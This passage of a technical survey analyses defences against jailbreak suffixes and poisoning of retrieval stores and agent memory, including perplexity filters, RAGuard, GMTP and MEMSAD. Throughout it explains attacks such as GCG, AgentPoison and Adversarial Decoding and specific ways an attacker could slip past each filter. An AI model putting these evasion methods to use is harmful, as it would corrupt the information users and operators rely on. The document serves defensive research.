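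With α at 0.1, the attack almost always passed the whole-text filter, but only about 20% of the strings passed the windowed one. Raising α further didn't help the attacker, because the 2023 optimizer then produced strings that were less effective than sending the harmful request with no suffix.

Shorter strings did better against the windowed filter. Jain and colleagues kept α at 0.1 and the window at ten tokens, and varied the length of the string:

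| Length of optimized string | Jailbreaks that succeeded (%) | Strings that passed the windowed filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32 | 17 |
| 10 tokens | 52 | 32 |
| 5 tokens | 34 | 27 |

An attack must both pass the filter and work. If the two were independent, about 17% of the ten-token strings would do both, compared with 5% of the 20-token strings. They may well not be independent, since the most fluent strings could also be the least effective. Even so, a 17% success rate would probably be little obstacle to an attacker who can retry. A ten-token window worked best for the defender on average, but the best window length varied with the length of the string, which the defender does not know in advance.

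All these attacks had the same budget as the original GCG work, 513,000 model evaluations spread over two models. Jain and colleagues limited their conclusion to the optimizers then available, and attackers have since adapted. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as now a de facto requirement for jailbreaks, which many methods meet even when it is not an explicit objective. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) gives the example of BEAST, an attack that picks from tokens to which a language model assigns high probability. In 21 examples scored with Qwen2.5, BEAST raised the average perplexity in nine and the maximum in only two.

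The fluency test may also overstate how well a perplexity filter would work on a retrieval corpus. A jailbreak string has to overcome training meant to stop it, but a planted passage only has to be more similar to the query than competing passages are. Many fluent sentences about the right subject are already fairly similar to the query, so the attacker has more room to keep the text readable.

### Google's work on Gemini

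Google has tried perplexity filters in a setting that resembles a document store more than chatbot prompts do. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studies attacks that hide instructions in untrusted data Gemini reads on a user's behalf, with the aim of making it mishandle the user's data or permissions. As with a poisoned corpus, the harmful text arrives among legitimate documents rather than from the user.

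Google DeepMind (2025) lists perplexity filtering among the baseline defences it tried, along with paraphrasing and classifiers. It says the baselines showed promise against basic, non-adaptive attacks, which are not built to get past a particular defence. This statement covers the baselines as a group and does not single out the perplexity filter.

Real documents are probably harder to screen than plain requests because they contain improbable text, such as code, web addresses and formulas. A threshold high enough to let that text through also lets through some optimized strings.

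### Choosing a scoring model

The choice of scoring model also affects the false alarm rate. Jain and colleagues tested five models of similar size and set each model's threshold by the same rule, yet the windowed filter flagged 2.5% of ordinary prompts with ChatGLM and 16.2% with Guanaco.

Perplexity is hard to compare between models partly because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a text the same total probability, with a summed loss of 325. The perplexity is exp(3.25), or about 26, for a model that splits the text into 100 tokens, but exp(2.5), or about 12, for one that splits it into 130. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* criticizes LLM-based perplexity as incomparable between models and hard to interpret. As a common measure, it uses an n-gram model, which scores text by how often short token sequences occur.

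Some products nevertheless ship with fixed thresholds. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* documents two checks in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots. Both use GPT-2 Large. According to NVIDIA, one flags a prompt when the perplexity of its beginning or end exceeds 1,845.65. This check suits GCG suffixes, but it would miss an odd string in the middle of a long document.

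The other NVIDIA check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result exceeds 89.79. It therefore tends to flag long, fluent text, such as the elaborate jailbreaks that people write by hand. It would be a poor choice for a document store because it would flag many legitimate documents. A well-written document with a perplexity of 15, for example, exceeds the limit once its length passes about 1,350.

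The scoring model should also have been trained on text like that in the store. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity among harmless prompts that contained code, mathematical expressions, misspellings, unusual symbols or non-English words. GPT-2 was trained mainly on English web pages, so in a multilingual store it would tend to flag documents because they aren't in English. A multilingual model should reduce these false alarms, but it might also assign lower perplexity to the mixed-language strings optimized against newer retrievers.

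*Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) looks for traces of intrusions in computer logs. It scores each new entry with a model trained on normal logs, using earlier entries as context. A line of codes that would have high perplexity under GPT-2 can then have low perplexity because similar lines came before it. The same approach might suit a store of part numbers or an assistant's memory, but an attacker could plant several similar entries there, so that the first ones serve as context for the rest and make them look normal.

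### Choosing a threshold

Text length has a large effect on perplexity even when writing quality is constant. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 texts from well-edited Wikipedia articles. Scores for texts under 25 tokens varied widely, with most between 100 and 1,000, and became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. In one example, a 17-token sentence about the emperor Nero scored 77 and the ten-token sentence after it scored 188, but the two together scored 61. A model has little context for predicting the first tokens of a text, and in a short text those tokens account for most of the score.

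Small edits can also change perplexity substantially. When Wang and colleagues removed the final punctuation mark from each text, average perplexity rose from 169 to 280. In a slightly different set of texts, adding one repetition of the last ten tokens cut the average from 412 to 36, because repeated phrases are easy for a language model to predict. A few extreme texts dominate these averages, but in almost 98% of the texts the repetition did not raise perplexity. The same effect explains why the rows of exclamation marks that Alon and Kamfonas set aside had such low perplexity. A planted passage that repeats itself can therefore pass a whole-text filter more easily without being any more coherent.

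For entries in an assistant's memory, the effect of length on perplexity can outweigh everything else. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad", and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The typing error raises perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does, so a threshold of 1,000, close to the best one that Alon and Kamfonas found for prompts, would flag the error and accept the reversal. Some one-word prompts in their data, such as "yes" and "continue", had no usable score because a model that predicts each token from those before it has nothing to predict.

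An operator can compensate for length by setting separate thresholds for short, medium and long entries, which is roughly what Alon and Kamfonas's classifier learned to do. Each group then needs its own clean examples.

Perplexity also varies with a collection's subject and style. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured clean passages with Llama-2-7B and found an average perplexity of 13.3 in HotpotQA, which is built from Wikipedia, and 20.1 in FiQA, which contains financial questions and answers. The standard deviation in FiQA was 13.9, so a passage scoring 34 is only one standard deviation above the average. The passage in the windowing example, with ten optimized tokens among 90 ordinary ones, scored 26 overall and would not stand out in FiQA.

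Setting the threshold at the highest clean score, as Jain and colleagues did, becomes less useful as a collection grows. Adding documents can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a single garbled table or scanning error may set the threshold. *Someone Hid It* (2026) tests an attack that alters a single document in collections of about 50,000. The attack raised the perplexity of every document it altered, but none exceeded the highest score among the originals, so a threshold set at that score would not have caught any of them.

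A threshold at a chosen percentile is less sensitive to a few strange documents, but the operator must accept a fixed number of false alarms. In the same experiment, deleting the 100 documents with the highest perplexity would have removed 0.2% of the collection and still missed most of the altered ones. The attack raised each document's perplexity above that of its original, so an operator who keeps earlier versions, as wikis do, could look for sudden increases between edits. This check doesn't work for new passages or memories, which have no earlier version.

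## Fluent optimized passages and finer-grained perplexity tests

HotFlip and GCG produce improbable text because nothing in their objectives discourages it. An attacker who expects a perplexity filter can score each candidate passage on both similarity and fluency:

score(p) = sim(q, p) − λ × ln perplexity(p)

Here sim(q, p) is the similarity between the query and the passage, and λ sets how much similarity the attacker will give up for more probable text. Alternatively, the attacker can cap perplexity and search for the passage most similar to the query within that limit.

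Suppose the search is choosing one token of a 50-token passage. Token A would raise similarity by 0.05, but its probability is 0.00001, so it would add 11.5/50 = 0.23 to the average loss. Token B would raise similarity by only 0.03, but its probability is 0.02, so it would add only 0.08. With λ at 0.2, A scores 0.05 − 0.046 = 0.004 and B scores 0.03 − 0.016 = 0.014. The search therefore picks B, whereas a search for similarity alone would pick A. Similar choices at every position bring the passage's perplexity close to that of ordinary text. An attacker who knows the defender's scoring model and threshold can set the search's perplexity limit just below that threshold, so that every passage the search returns will pass.

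A perplexity limit can lower the highest similarity score an attacker's passage can reach, but can't raise it. However, a planted passage only has to rank in the top *k*. If a system retrieves five passages, the fifth-best clean passage scores 0.62, and an unrestricted search reaches 0.80, the attacker can give up almost 0.18 in similarity and still get the passage retrieved.

Keeping perplexity under a limit also makes the search slower. Each candidate needs a language-model score as well as a similarity score, and if only one in twenty stays under the limit, the search has to examine twenty times as many to have the same choice. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* describes an attack that avoids this by altering the embeddings of a whole document at once, then converting them back to text with a decoder trained on ordinary documents. Its passages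 had lower perplexity than HotFlip's and took under two minutes each, about a quarter of the time the fastest HotFlip version needed. The attack is only meant to fill the results with useless documents, so its passages don't have to make sense.

### AgentPoison

AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang et al., 2024) applied a fluency limit to an attack on agent memory. The targeted agents store records of past tasks, each with the earlier query as its key and what the agent did as its value. When a new query arrives, the agent retrieves the records with the most similar keys and uses them as examples. The attacker plants a few records whose keys are ordinary queries with a trigger inserted and whose values lead the agent towards a harmful action. The agent then retrieves these records when a user's query contains the trigger.

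The search for the trigger is a constrained problem:

minimize L_uni + λ × L_cpt, subject to L_tar ≤ η_tar and L_coh ≤ η_coh

L_uni is low when queries with the trigger lie far from ordinary queries in embedding space, and L_cpt is low when the queries with the trigger lie close to one another. L_tar is low when the agent is likely to take the harmful action. L_coh is GPT-2's average loss on the whole query, including the trigger, which is the logarithm of the query's perplexity. The two η values are upper limits.

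Chen and colleagues ran the attack with and without the limit on L_coh against three agents, one that drove a simulated car, one that answered questions and one that managed health records. In the table, retrieval success is the percentage of triggered queries for which every retrieved record was planted.

| Agent | Perplexity with limit | Perplexity without limit | Retrieval success with limit (%) | Retrieval success without limit (%) |
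|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 14.8 | 36.6 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| Question answering | 76.6 | 81.8 | 65.5 | 67.7 |
| Health records | 505.0 | 955.4 | 98.9 | 95.4 |

For the driving agent, the limit cut perplexity by 60% and lowered retrieval success by 3.5 points. For the health-records agent, perplexity nearly halved and retrieval success rose. The limit is unlikely to have helped retrieval directly, so some of these small differences may be due to chance. Average perplexity also ranges from 15 to 505 across the three agents, so a threshold would have to be fitted to each agent separately.

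Chen and colleagues found that queries with AgentPoison triggers had almost the same perplexity distribution as benign queries, while queries with GCG triggers stood out. With a perplexity filter on the queries, GCG triggers led the driving agent to the harmful outcome in 4.6% of tests, compared with 37 to 43% without it, depending on the model and retriever. AgentPoison triggers still succeeded in 47.2% of tests with the filter, compared with 55 to 60% without it.

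These comparisons cover queries that carry the trigger, not the stored entries that a screen on memory would examine. The planted keys are also queries containing the trigger, so their perplexity should be similar. A screen that scored whole records would also include the values, which the comparisons did not test. L_uni and L_cpt also push the planted keys into a compact region of embedding space, away from the other entries, and the fluency limit does not remove this trace.

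### Fluency and readability

BEAST keeps perplexity low, but its output is easy to recognize as gibberish, according to *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024). The paper's method builds a text one token at a time from continuations that a language model proposes, and keeps the versions that best combine readability with the attacker's other aims, such as similarity to the target queries.

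They tested two filters on the output of both methods. One computed perplexity with Llama-2-7B, and the other asked GPT-4o to rate how readable each text was on a scale from 0 to 5. For each filter, they set the threshold so that it caught 80% of the planted passages and then measured the percentage of legitimate documents it flagged:

| Method that wrote the passages | Perplexity filter: false positives (%) | Readability filter: false positives (%) |
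|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial Decoding | 16.7 | 63.3 |

The readability filter separated BEAST's passages from real documents with no false alarms, but it was nearly useless against Adversarial Decoding's passages, which are written to be readable. Perplexity did about equally well on both, so it still helped somewhat where the readability filter failed. This is probably because Adversarial Decoding rewards readability directly and low perplexity only indirectly. An attacker could also target low perplexity directly, since Zhang and colleagues note that adding an objective to their method requires only another scoring function.

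All the false positive rates in the table are multiples of one thirtieth, so the sample of legitimate documents may have been as small as 30. In that case, the difference between 13.3% and 16.7% is one document. A filter with either rate would be unworkable on its own. In a store of 2.7 million passages, it would raise about 360,000 or 450,000 false alarms and still miss a fifth of the planted passages.

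Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on jailbreak prompts, with ordinary user prompts as the legitimate texts. To catch 80% of the jailbreaks from either method, the perplexity filter had to flag 99% of the ordinary prompts. The other 20% of jailbreaks scored below that threshold, as did 1% of ordinary prompts, so flagging unusually low scores would have worked better than flagging high ones. Repetitive text also has low perplexity, so a screen with only an upper threshold can miss it too.

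Readability scores also depend on the rater. Zhang and colleagues had three student volunteers and GPT-4o rate texts generated at several levels of readability. At the level their attack aims for, the students gave an average of 3.9 out of 5 and GPT-4o gave 2.1. A text with a low GPT-4o score may therefore look fine to a person reviewing flagged entries.

### What fluency costs the attacker

Zhang and colleagues added a readable optimized ending to each of 20 misinformation documents and tested them on questions that had not been used in the optimization. With Contriever, the share of questions for which the document reached the top five rose from 4.5% to 33.5%. With GTE, a newer retriever, it rose from 17.0% to 34.0%, and with a version of GTE built on a larger language model, from 16.5% to 43.0%. Readable text can raise a passage's rank substantially, but the document still missed the top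 five for most questions.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, compared this method with Phantom, an attack that uses HotFlip and sets no limit on perplexity. Both attacks were designed to make a system refuse to answer any question containing one particular word. For each attack, Kim and colleagues planted five passages, asked 200 questions with that word added, and counted how many times, out of a possible 1,000, a planted passage appeared in the top ten. They also applied a GPT-2 perplexity filter with a threshold of 200.

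| Retriever | Dataset | Phantom: appearances | Adversarial Decoding: appearances | Adversarial Decoding: removed by perplexity filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Natural Questions | 145 | 84 | 54.8 |
| DPR | HotpotQA | 447 | 133 | 61.7 |
| DPR | MS MARCO | 246 | 70 | 21.0 |
| Contriever-ms | Natural Questions | 964 | 203 | 86.7 |
| Contriever-ms | HotpotQA | 934 | 215 | 66.5 |
| Contriever-ms | MS MARCO | 910 | 94 | 2.1 |

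The perplexity filter removed every Phantom passage. On Contriever-ms, Adversarial Decoding's fluent passages appeared only about a tenth to a quarter as often as Phantom's, which suggests that fluency can make an attack much less effective. Some of this difference may instead be due to passage length, which also differed, or to Phantom's use of the retriever's gradients, since Adversarial Decoding needs only its embeddings.

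Passages that appeared less often did not always cause fewer refusals. On Natural Questions with Contriever-ms, the fluent passages caused a refusal for 44.0% of questions, compared with 99.5% for Phantom. On HotpotQA, they caused a refusal for 43.5% of questions, compared with 36.5% for Phantom, although they appeared less than a quarter as often.

The perplexity filter's results for fluent passages range from 2.1% to 86.7%, but each figure is based on only five passages. If one frequently retrieved passage scores 190 instead of 210, the percentage drops sharply. The results show that a fixed threshold is unreliable against this attack, but not how often it fails.

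### Comparing the two halves of a passage

A passage made to be both retrievable and persuasive may still have uneven fluency, with the improbable tokens concentrated in one part. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, describe a filter called RAGuard that tests for this. It splits each retrieved passage R into two halves, R_pre and R_post, and computes the average loss of each:

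f(R) = −(1/|R|) × Σ ln p(rᵢ | r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

|R| is the length of the text and rᵢ is its i-th word. Cheng and colleagues call f perplexity, but it is the logarithm of perplexity as defined earlier. From the two halves they compute a difference and a maximum:

PD(R) = f(R_pre) − f(R_post)

PM(R) = max( f(R_pre), f(R_post) )

Since f is a logarithm, PD measures the ratio between the two perplexities. A PD of 0.69 means that the first half has twice the perplexity of the second. The maximum is meant to catch passages in which both halves are improbable, since the difference between the halves may be small.

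Suppose the first half of a passage has an average loss of 6.0 and the second half 2.5. The whole passage averages 4.25, for a perplexity of about 70, which is unremarkable in many stores. PD is 3.5, so the first half's perplexity is about 33 times the second's. PD works well on two-part passages like those of Zou and colleagues.

RAGuard sets its thresholds by scoring 1,000 random passages from the store. It flags a retrieved passage if its PD is in the top or bottom 2.5% of that sample, or if its PM is in the top 2.5%. On passages like those in the sample, the PD test alone falsely flags about 5%, and the PM test can add up to 2.5 percentage points. Because the thresholds are percentiles, they adapt to a store of contracts or part numbers without manual tuning. A few planted passages hardly affect them in a large store, but in an assistant memory with 200 entries, the top 2.5% is five entries,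 so an attacker could fill it by planting five.

Half-passages are coarse windows, so PD and PM depend on where the optimized tokens fall. In the earlier example of ten optimized tokens (loss 10) among 90 ordinary ones (loss 2.5), if all ten are in the same half, that half averages 4.0 and PD is 1.5 in absolute value. If five fall in each half, both halves average 3.25 and PD is zero. PM is then 3.25, the same as for the whole passage, so splitting the passage doesn't help.

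RAGuard's third test flags passages that are unusually similar to the query. RAGuard retrieves 15 passages instead of five so that enough clean ones remain, and gives the LLM the best five that pass the tests. Cheng and colleagues tested it with Contriever and GPT-2 on PoisonedRAG and three other attacks. The table compares its results on PoisonedRAG, in per cent, with those of filters that use whole-text and windowed perplexity.

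| Dataset | Whole text: missed | Whole text: false positives | Windowed: missed | Windowed: false positives | RAGuard: missed | RAGuard: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.7 | 69.7 | 29.2 | 20.4 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| MS MARCO | 41.6 | 39.6 | 28.5 | 19.7 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| HotpotQA | 58.7 | 70.4 | 27.4 | 19.3 | 5.9 | 9.9 |

The other attacks were prompt injection, Phantom, and a jamming attack that makes the system refuse to answer. RAGuard missed at most 8.5% of the passages from these attacks on any dataset. Without the similarity test, the two perplexity tests missed 10.7% of PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions, 29.5% on HotpotQA and 35.0% on MS MARCO, with false positive rates of 2.5 to 4.6%. A large part of RAGuard's reported success on HotpotQA and MS MARCO therefore depends on the similarity test.

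However, RAGuard's reported rates can't all come from applying the same thresholds to the same passages. RAGuard flags a passage that fails any of its three tests, so a planted passage escapes only if it passes all of them. On MS MARCO, the perplexity tests alone missed 35.0% of planted passages and the similarity test alone missed 79.8%, so at least 14.8% must have escaped both. Yet the full system is reported to have missed only 7.6%. The false positive rates are also inconsistent. Adding a test can't reduce the number of flagged passages, but on Natural Questions, the difference and similarity tests together flagged 40.0% of clean passages, while the full system flagged 2.8%.

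The similarity test can't have worked as described either. Its threshold is the 97.5th percentile of similarity among the random sample. In a store of 2.7 million passages, about 67,000 would exceed that threshold for any given query, including the 15 the retriever returns. The test would therefore flag every retrieved passage, so the experiments must have used some other reference. Comparing the halves of a passage is still a sensible idea, but RAGuard's experiments need to be rerun independently before anyone relies on the reported error rates.

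Cheng and colleagues also report two attacks they call adaptive. In one, GPT-4 rewrote the planted passages, and RAGuard missed 4.3 to 7.7% of them. In the other, people rewrote the passages by hand to resemble clean text, and RAGuard missed 0.8 to 2.3%, a smaller share than with the original PoisonedRAG passages. Neither attack used RAGuard's scores to choose between versions of a passage. An attacker who knew the filter could compute PD and PM with GPT-2, which is public, and keep only passages with unremarkable values for both, but Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

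### Testing the tokens that matter most for similarity

GMTP (Gradient-based Masked Token Probability), the defence that Kim and colleagues propose, uses the attacker's own tool, the retriever's gradients, to decide where to look. It applies them to a finished passage to find the tokens that the similarity score depends on most:

g_t = ‖ ∇_{e_t} sim(E_q(q), E_p(p)) ‖

As before, e_t is the vector of token t. A large g_t means a small change to the token would greatly affect the score. GMTP keeps up to ten tokens with the largest g_t values, provided they are above the passage's average.

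It then hides each of these tokens in turn and has BERT estimate how probable the original token is in the gap. BERT is an older language model trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of the ten tokens will be ordinary words, so GMTP averages only the five lowest probabilities. This average is the passage's P-score. GMTP removes the passage if its P-score falls below

τ = λ × (average P-score of 1,000 passages known to answer a query)

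with λ at 0.1 by default (a different λ from the one in the attacker's objective).

On Natural Questions with DPR, the average P-score was 0.225, so the threshold was about 0.0225. GMTP would keep a passage whose five lowest probabilities are 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.40, because its P-score is 0.21. It would remove one with 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01, which has a P-score of 0.003. The other tokens in the passage have no direct effect on the score, so an attacker can't hide a short optimized string by surrounding it with fluent text, as they could with whole-text perplexity. Unlike a fixed window, the test can pick out optimized tokens wherever they are in the passage. Kim and colleagues found that 79 to 95% of the tokens GMTP singled out on DPR were inserted by an attack.

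Kim and colleagues tested GMTP against PoisonedRAG, Phantom and Adversarial Decoding, using the retrievers DPR and Contriever-ms on three datasets. GMTP removed 98.7 to 100% of the appearances of PoisonedRAG passages in the search results, all of Phantom's, and 96.7 to 100% of Adversarial Decoding's. On MS MARCO with Contriever-ms, it removed 100% of Adversarial Decoding's appearances, while the perplexity filter had removed only 2.1%. The fluent passages had an average P-score below 0.006 in every setting, compared with averages of 0.14 to 0.33 for clean passages. Kim and colleagues suggest that even a search that rewards natural text has to accept some improbable tokens to raise similarity.

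Because the gap is wide, the exact threshold matters less. Setting it from random passages instead of known answers lowered the average P-score on Natural Questions with DPR from 0.225 to 0.075, but GMTP still removed at least 98.1% of the appearances of planted passages in every test. This helps operators who have no collection of questions with matching answers. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a related model, made almost no difference.

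GMTP flagged about 4 to 5% of legitimate passages when there was no attack, but it affected search results more than this suggests. Kim and colleagues measured ranking quality with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards putting relevant passages near the top. With Contriever-ms and no attack, GMTP lowered nDCG from 0.488 to 0.452 on Natural Questions, from 0.604 to 0.519 on HotpotQA and from 0.515 to 0.386 on MS MARCO. The MS MARCO score fell by a quarter, while the perplexity filter barely lowered the score. The drops are probably this large because GMTP removes relevant passages more often than irrelevant ones. A relevant passage often answers the question with a name or a number, which is hard to guess when hidden and also important to the passage's similarity to the query. MS MARCO has on average about one relevant passage per question, so a single mistake can remove the only good result.

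GMTP needs a query to compute the gradients, so it runs each time a user asks a question, on the ten passages retrieved. An operator could scan a store in advance only by guessing what users will ask. GMTP also needs the retriever's weights, which rules out embedding services that return only vectors. It adds a modest amount of time, about 20% less than the perplexity filter did in Kim and colleagues' tests.

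None of the attackers in these tests knew about GMTP, but one experiment gives an idea of what an attacker who did might try. Kim and colleagues reduced the number of optimized tokens in PoisonedRAG passages from the usual 30 and counted how often the passages appeared in DPR's top ten, again out of a maximum of 1,000. The number left after filtering is calculated from the percentage that GMTP removed.

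| Optimized tokens | Natural Questions: before / after | HotpotQA: before / after | MS MARCO: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 / 140 | 396 / 118 | 177 / 76 |
| 5 | 571 / 21 | 781 / 6 | 535 / 8 |
| 10 | 678 / 1 | 833 / 2 | 693 / 1 |

Without a filter, more optimization helps the attacker. With GMTP, passages with one optimized token did best by a wide margin. They were still retrieved fairly often because the false claim they contain is already on the subject of the question. Passages from Phantom and Adversarial Decoding, which target every question containing a certain word, lacked this advantage and were never retrieved with only one optimized token.

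A more determined attacker could add BERT's probabilities to the objective, just as earlier attackers added perplexity. The search would have to find tokens that both raise similarity and are easy to guess from the surrounding words. This may be much harder than lowering average perplexity, because fluent text elsewhere in the passage would not offset a few bad tokens, but none of these experiments tested it. The advantage might not last, since Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) report in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that adaptive versions of their own attack, which needs only a short optimized prefix, reliably got past the existing defences they evaluated.

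## Screening by position in embedding space

A fluent adversarial passage can often get past perplexity tests, but its embedding must still lie close enough to a query's for the retriever to return it. Some embedding screens therefore flag entries that lie unusually close to the queries users ask, since someone may have planted them to be retrieved. Others flag entries that lie far from the clean ones, assuming that planted text differs from the rest of the store.

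### Distance from clean entries

The simplest distance score compares each entry with the centroid, which is the average of all the embeddings in the store. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, uses

d(x) = 1 − cos(e_x, ē)

where e_x is the entry's embedding and ē is the centroid. This score works poorly in a store that covers several subjects. If a company keeps 900 personnel policies and 100 engineering notes, the centroid lies among the policies and every engineering note looks unusual. Averaging the distance to an entry's ten nearest neighbours avoids the problem, since each engineering note has others nearby. But an attacker who plants eleven near-copies of a passage gives each copy ten close neighbours. To prevent that, the defender has to measure distances only to entries known to be clean.

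Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how the clean entries are spread out:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is the entry's embedding, μ is the average clean embedding, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the clean embeddings vary in each direction. For example, suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the clean embeddings are centred on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 0.5 along the first axis, 0.05 along the second, and no correlation between them. An entry at (0.9, 0) is farther from the centre than one at (0, 0.5), but its Mahalanobis distance is only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, compared with 0.5/0.05 = 10 for the other entry, because clean embeddings vary much less along the second axis.

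Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, found a case where this difference matters. They attacked medical document stores with documents that consisted of the target query followed by text the attacker wanted to spread, such as a false treatment recommendation. The added text moved the document's embedding mostly at right angles to the query's, which barely changes the inner product between them. If the query's embedding is (1, 0) and the added text shifts the document's to (1, 0.8), the inner product is still 1. Genuine passages were often not very similar to the query, so the planted documents tended to rank near the top. The attack usually still worked when GPT-4 rephrased the queries.

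The same geometry made the planted documents detectable. Genuine passages returned by the retriever tended to be nearly perpendicular to the query, while the planted documents stayed close to it, in a direction where clean documents vary little. Xian and colleagues report near-perfect detection, on both their own attack and existing ones, using a distance measure that accounts for how much clean documents vary in each direction. Embedding norms and ordinary distance did not separate the two groups. However, their planted documents all begin with a question, which must be rare in a medical textbook. The separation would probably be weaker in a help forum, where many genuine entries also begin with a question.

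Estimating a covariance matrix also takes a lot of clean data. For 384-dimensional embeddings, the matrix has 73,920 distinct values, too many to estimate reliably from a personal memory with a few hundred entries. If those entries happen not to vary in some direction, a new clean entry that differs from them in that direction gets a very high outlier score.

How much planted text stands out also depends on the store. Thornton compared a security question-and-answer site with a collection of Wikipedia articles and found that the difficulty of detection differed by a factor of 13 to 62. Text about bypassing a login is unusual in an encyclopedia but ordinary on a security site. Thornton labels this part exploratory, and the comparison began with only nine attacks per collection.

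Distance screens should therefore work best against text unlike the rest of the store. The original AgentPoison is a plausible target because its planted entries lie apart from the others. A false answer to a common question is much harder to catch, since it should lie near the genuine passages on that question.

### Groups of planted passages

Attackers often plant several passages for the same question, and these tend to resemble one another. *GuardRAG* (2026) examines 900 sets of retrieved passages from three attacks and three datasets. In 896 of them, the poisoned passages were closer to one another than to the clean ones. In 862, a clustering algorithm put all the poisoned passages in a single group. GuardRAG therefore retrieves more passages than it needs, removes duplicates, clusters the rest and discards suspicious clusters.

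Genuine passages can form tight groups too. Five news reports of one event, or five versions of a company's leave policy, might be as close together as five planted passages. Removing duplicates helps only when the wording is nearly identical. Closeness alone is therefore not enough for a cluster filter to separate planted groups from genuine ones.

The method is also less effective against a single planted passage. *TrustRAG* (2025), which groups retrieved passages with k-means clustering, reports that single malicious passages are scattered among the clean ones. The filter may then discard clean passages that share a cluster with the planted one. TrustRAG adds a check based on short word sequences to keep these clean passages.

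A defender can combine the two approaches by computing Mahalanobis distance only against an entry's neighbourhood, which should suit a lone optimized passage. Another way is to treat the retrieved passages as a graph and look for an unusually well-connected part, which should suit a set of near-copies. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect would need both methods and would have to accept the false alarms from both.

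### Closeness to users' queries

MEMSAD, the detector that Gowda proposes, treats a planted entry's unavoidable similarity to its target query as the warning sign. It scores a candidate memory c against its log of recent queries:

s(c) = ½ × max cos(E(c), E(q)) + ½ × average cos(E(c), E(q))

E is the encoder, and the maximum and the average run over the queries q in the log. The maximum is meant to catch an entry aimed at one query, and the average is meant to catch an entry that matches many queries moderately well. The threshold is again two standard deviations above the average score of clean memories.

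Suppose a log holds five queries, three of which ask about the user's flight on Friday, and the assistant is about to save the memory that the flight leaves at 9:40. The memory's cosine similarities with the five queries are 0.80, 0.76, 0.72, 0.12 and 0.10, so the maximum is 0.80, the average is 0.50 and the score is 0.65. If the clean memories have a mean score of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.48 and MEMSAD rejects the memory.

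But the memory is true, and the user keeps asking for it. A planted memory that gives the departure time as 11:40 differs from it by two digits and would score almost the same. A memory that the user's aunt keeps bees, which nobody has asked about, might have a highest cosine of 0.20 and an average of 0.12. It would score 0.16 and pass easily. The score measures how useful an entry is likely to be to the retriever, so a correct answer looks more suspicious when users ask the question often.

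Kim and colleagues make the same objection to filters for document stores. Planted passages and relevant clean passages both lie close to the query, so a filter that uses only embeddings may confuse the two. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, found a similar problem in logs of agents' actions. A detector that looked for a memory lookup followed by an outgoing message had false positive rates of 24.7 to 57.6%, because harmless agents also look things up before they write. MEMSAD uses embeddings instead of action logs, but many legitimate entries are also similar to a query, as every successful attack must be.

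### What the gradient coupling theorem guarantees

MEMSAD's main theoretical claim is that an attacker can't make a planted entry less suspicious without also making it harder to retrieve. Let R be the cosine between the candidate and its closest query in the log, and let D = g(R) be a suspicion score that always rises with R. The chain rule of calculus gives

∇D = g′(R) × ∇R

Since g′(R) is positive, the gradients of D and R point in the same direction, so any small continuous move of the embedding that lowers D also lowers R. If the suspicion score D equals R, an attacker who lowers D from 0.80 to 0.75 also lowers the passage's similarity to the query by 0.05.

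The link holds for the attack only if the closest query in the log is the one the attacker is targeting. If the victim's query isn't in the log, the attacker can move away from every logged query and towards the victim's. Users also partly control the log. Gowda concedes that the guarantee fails if a colluding user fills the history with crafted queries, and a MINJA attacker can send queries. The log held 20 queries in the preprint's timing test, so if users shared a log of that size, 20 new queries would replace all the earlier ones.

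Even when the victim's query is in the log, the theorem shows only that evading the detector lowers a planted memory's similarity to that query, not whether it lowers it enough to prevent retrieval. For example, suppose a detector uses only the maximum, with a threshold of 0.60, and the fifth-best clean memory for the victim's query has a cosine of 0.45. If the attacker lowers a planted memory's cosine from 0.80 to 0.55, the memory passes the filter and is still among the five that the system retrieves.

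MEMSAD's actual score has a further gap because it includes the average over all logged queries. Gowda acknowledges that the strict identity holds only for the maximum, but argues that under an extra assumption, any small move that lowers the combined score must also lower the maximum. The proof shows only that the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart, which doesn't guarantee this. For example, an attacker could raise the highest cosine from 0.70 to 0.71 while cutting the average from 0.40 to 0.34. The combined score would fall from 0.55 to 0.525 even though the entry had moved closer to the victim's query.

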